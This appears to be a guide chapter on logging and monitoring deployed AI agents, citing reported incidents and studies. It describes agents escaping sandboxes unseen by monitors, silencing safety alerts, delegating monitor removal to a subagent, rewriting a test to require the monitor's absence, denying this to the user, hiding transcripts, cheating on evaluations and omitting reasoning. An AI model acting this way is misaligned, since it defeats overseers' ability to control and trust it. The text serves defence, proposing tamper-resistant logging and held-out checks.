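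Even a complete list of actions doesn't always reveal what an agent is doing. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, describes an AISI test in which researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor read the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

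Limiting permissions is safer than relying on a monitor to detect misuse, because an agent without permission to delete customer records can't delete them, whatever it writes. But an agent used to clean up a database needs permission to delete some data, and the deployer still depends on approval and monitoring for those deletions.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 show why an agent must not have access to the logs. Both happened during routine engineering work inside the company.

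On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback from Slack into test tasks without posting any messages there. After the agent processed 82 messages, the misalignment monitor couldn't save its findings and the job stopped, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). The researcher told the agent to change the storage location and run the job again.

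Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent first decided the ban on messages did not cover safety alerts, then changed its mind and ordered a second agent to suppress them. The second agent emptied the alert recipient lists, so the monitor kept recording findings that nobody received.

Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent was copying part of a program from existing code. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor, but it handed the job to a subagent with looser instructions, and the migration removed the monitor. The migration also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked directly, Astra denied having removed the monitor.

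OpenAI detected both cases the same day, but its systems didn't automatically stop either run. The company says the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). OpenAI doesn't have a satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. Deployers need the same protection for their logs whether an agent weakens monitoring intentionally or because it misunderstood its instructions.

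Agents have also deliberately interfered with records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a security test. They tried to cover up their transcripts because they believed this would raise their score, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

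The deployer should run the logger as a separate service, under an account the agent can't use. The agent's program should be able to send new entries but not change old ones or edit the list of people who receive alerts. A gateway that all the agent's calls must pass through can record them even if the agent alters its own code. Another outside program should compare the running jobs with the incoming records and stop any job that sends none. A test in the agent's code repository can't do this, because the agent could rewrite it.

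Logs can miss programs that an agent starts. In several cases, an agent under observation launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to shut down any workload that doesn't meet its monitoring requirements. An outside logger will also miss an unmonitored program unless the deployer allows access to models and tools only through the gateway.

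Reviewers can also miss a change that the log records correctly. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that people who read an agent's account of its work tend to accept its stated intent. Astra's report on the migration didn't mention the monitor, so a reviewer would have had to look at the code changes to learn it was gone.

### When blocked answers become training penalties

A developer may want to use blocked answers as training data, penalising the model whenever the filter stops something. Blocks would then probably fall, but the fall could mean that the model has improved or that it has learned what the filter overlooks. Here are two ways in which the chatbot's weekly blocks could drop from 2,000 to about 1,200:

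| | Harmful answers | Correct blocks | False blocks | All blocks | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,112 | 1,001 | 999 | 2,000 | 111 |
| Model writes less harm | 223 | 201 | 1,000 | 1,201 | 22 |
| Model evades the filter | 1,112 | 201 | 999 | 1,200 | 911 |

The gap between logged outputs and what users receive is practically the same size whether training improves the model or teaches it to evade the filter, but users receive about 40 times as many harmful answers from the model that evades the filter. People could tell the two models apart by labelling 10,000 random delivered answers. They would find about nine harmful answers if the model had learned to evade the filter, and most likely none if it had improved.

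The penalties could also discourage harmless answers, since half of the original blocks were mistakes. A cookery chatbot, for example, might stop explaining how to joint a chicken. Reviewers can remove the false blocks before training, but the model could still learn to evade the filter.

A deployer can create the same problem without any training. If it tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one with the fewest blocked outputs, it may have chosen the prompt whose harmful answers the filter most often misses.

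Blocking an answer before it reaches the user doesn't change the model, so the problem arises only if someone uses the blocks to train the model or to choose between model versions or prompts.

Training against bad behaviour can also work. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company taught two models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, wrote that the effort had backfired, which is too strong for these results. OpenAI did warn that such training could teach a model to scheme more covertly, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have affected the results.

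The best protection is to keep a second classifier and a set of human-labelled samples that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. If the filter flags far fewer outputs after training but the second classifier does not, the model has probably learned to avoid the filter. The deployer also needs the human-labelled samples because the two classifiers may share blind spots. Each time the deployer rejects a model because of these held-out results, it begins to select for models that do well on them, so it should collect new samples regularly.

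### Reasoning that never reaches the log

A raw output contains what the model wrote, which may leave out much of what led to the answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Some deployers can't record even the raw output, because their provider withholds blocked text.

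Written reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. In a 2025 experiment described by Exame, Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint passed under other measures. An unmentioned hint is therefore weaker evidence of misleading reasoning than it first seems.

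Asking the model afterwards what it did is unreliable. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five cheated. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated. When asked, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

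These limits make a fall in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the safety overview that reports this result, Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but some of the difference in flags could come from misbehaviour that the monitor can no longer detect.

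Reasoning is still worth keeping where the provider supplies it. Exame mentions other research in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions. Because the reasoning can also lead a monitor to drop a correct suspicion, the deployer could have the monitor judge the answer and actions alone, then judge them again with the reasoning, and store both verdicts. A person can review the cases where the verdicts differ.

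To find an influence that is missing from the model's written reasoning, the deployer can change one detail of a stored prompt and send both versions several times. If a recruitment chatbot consistently rates the same CV lower under one name than another, the name affects the rating, regardless of the written reasoning. The test can only detect the influence of details that someone thinks to change.
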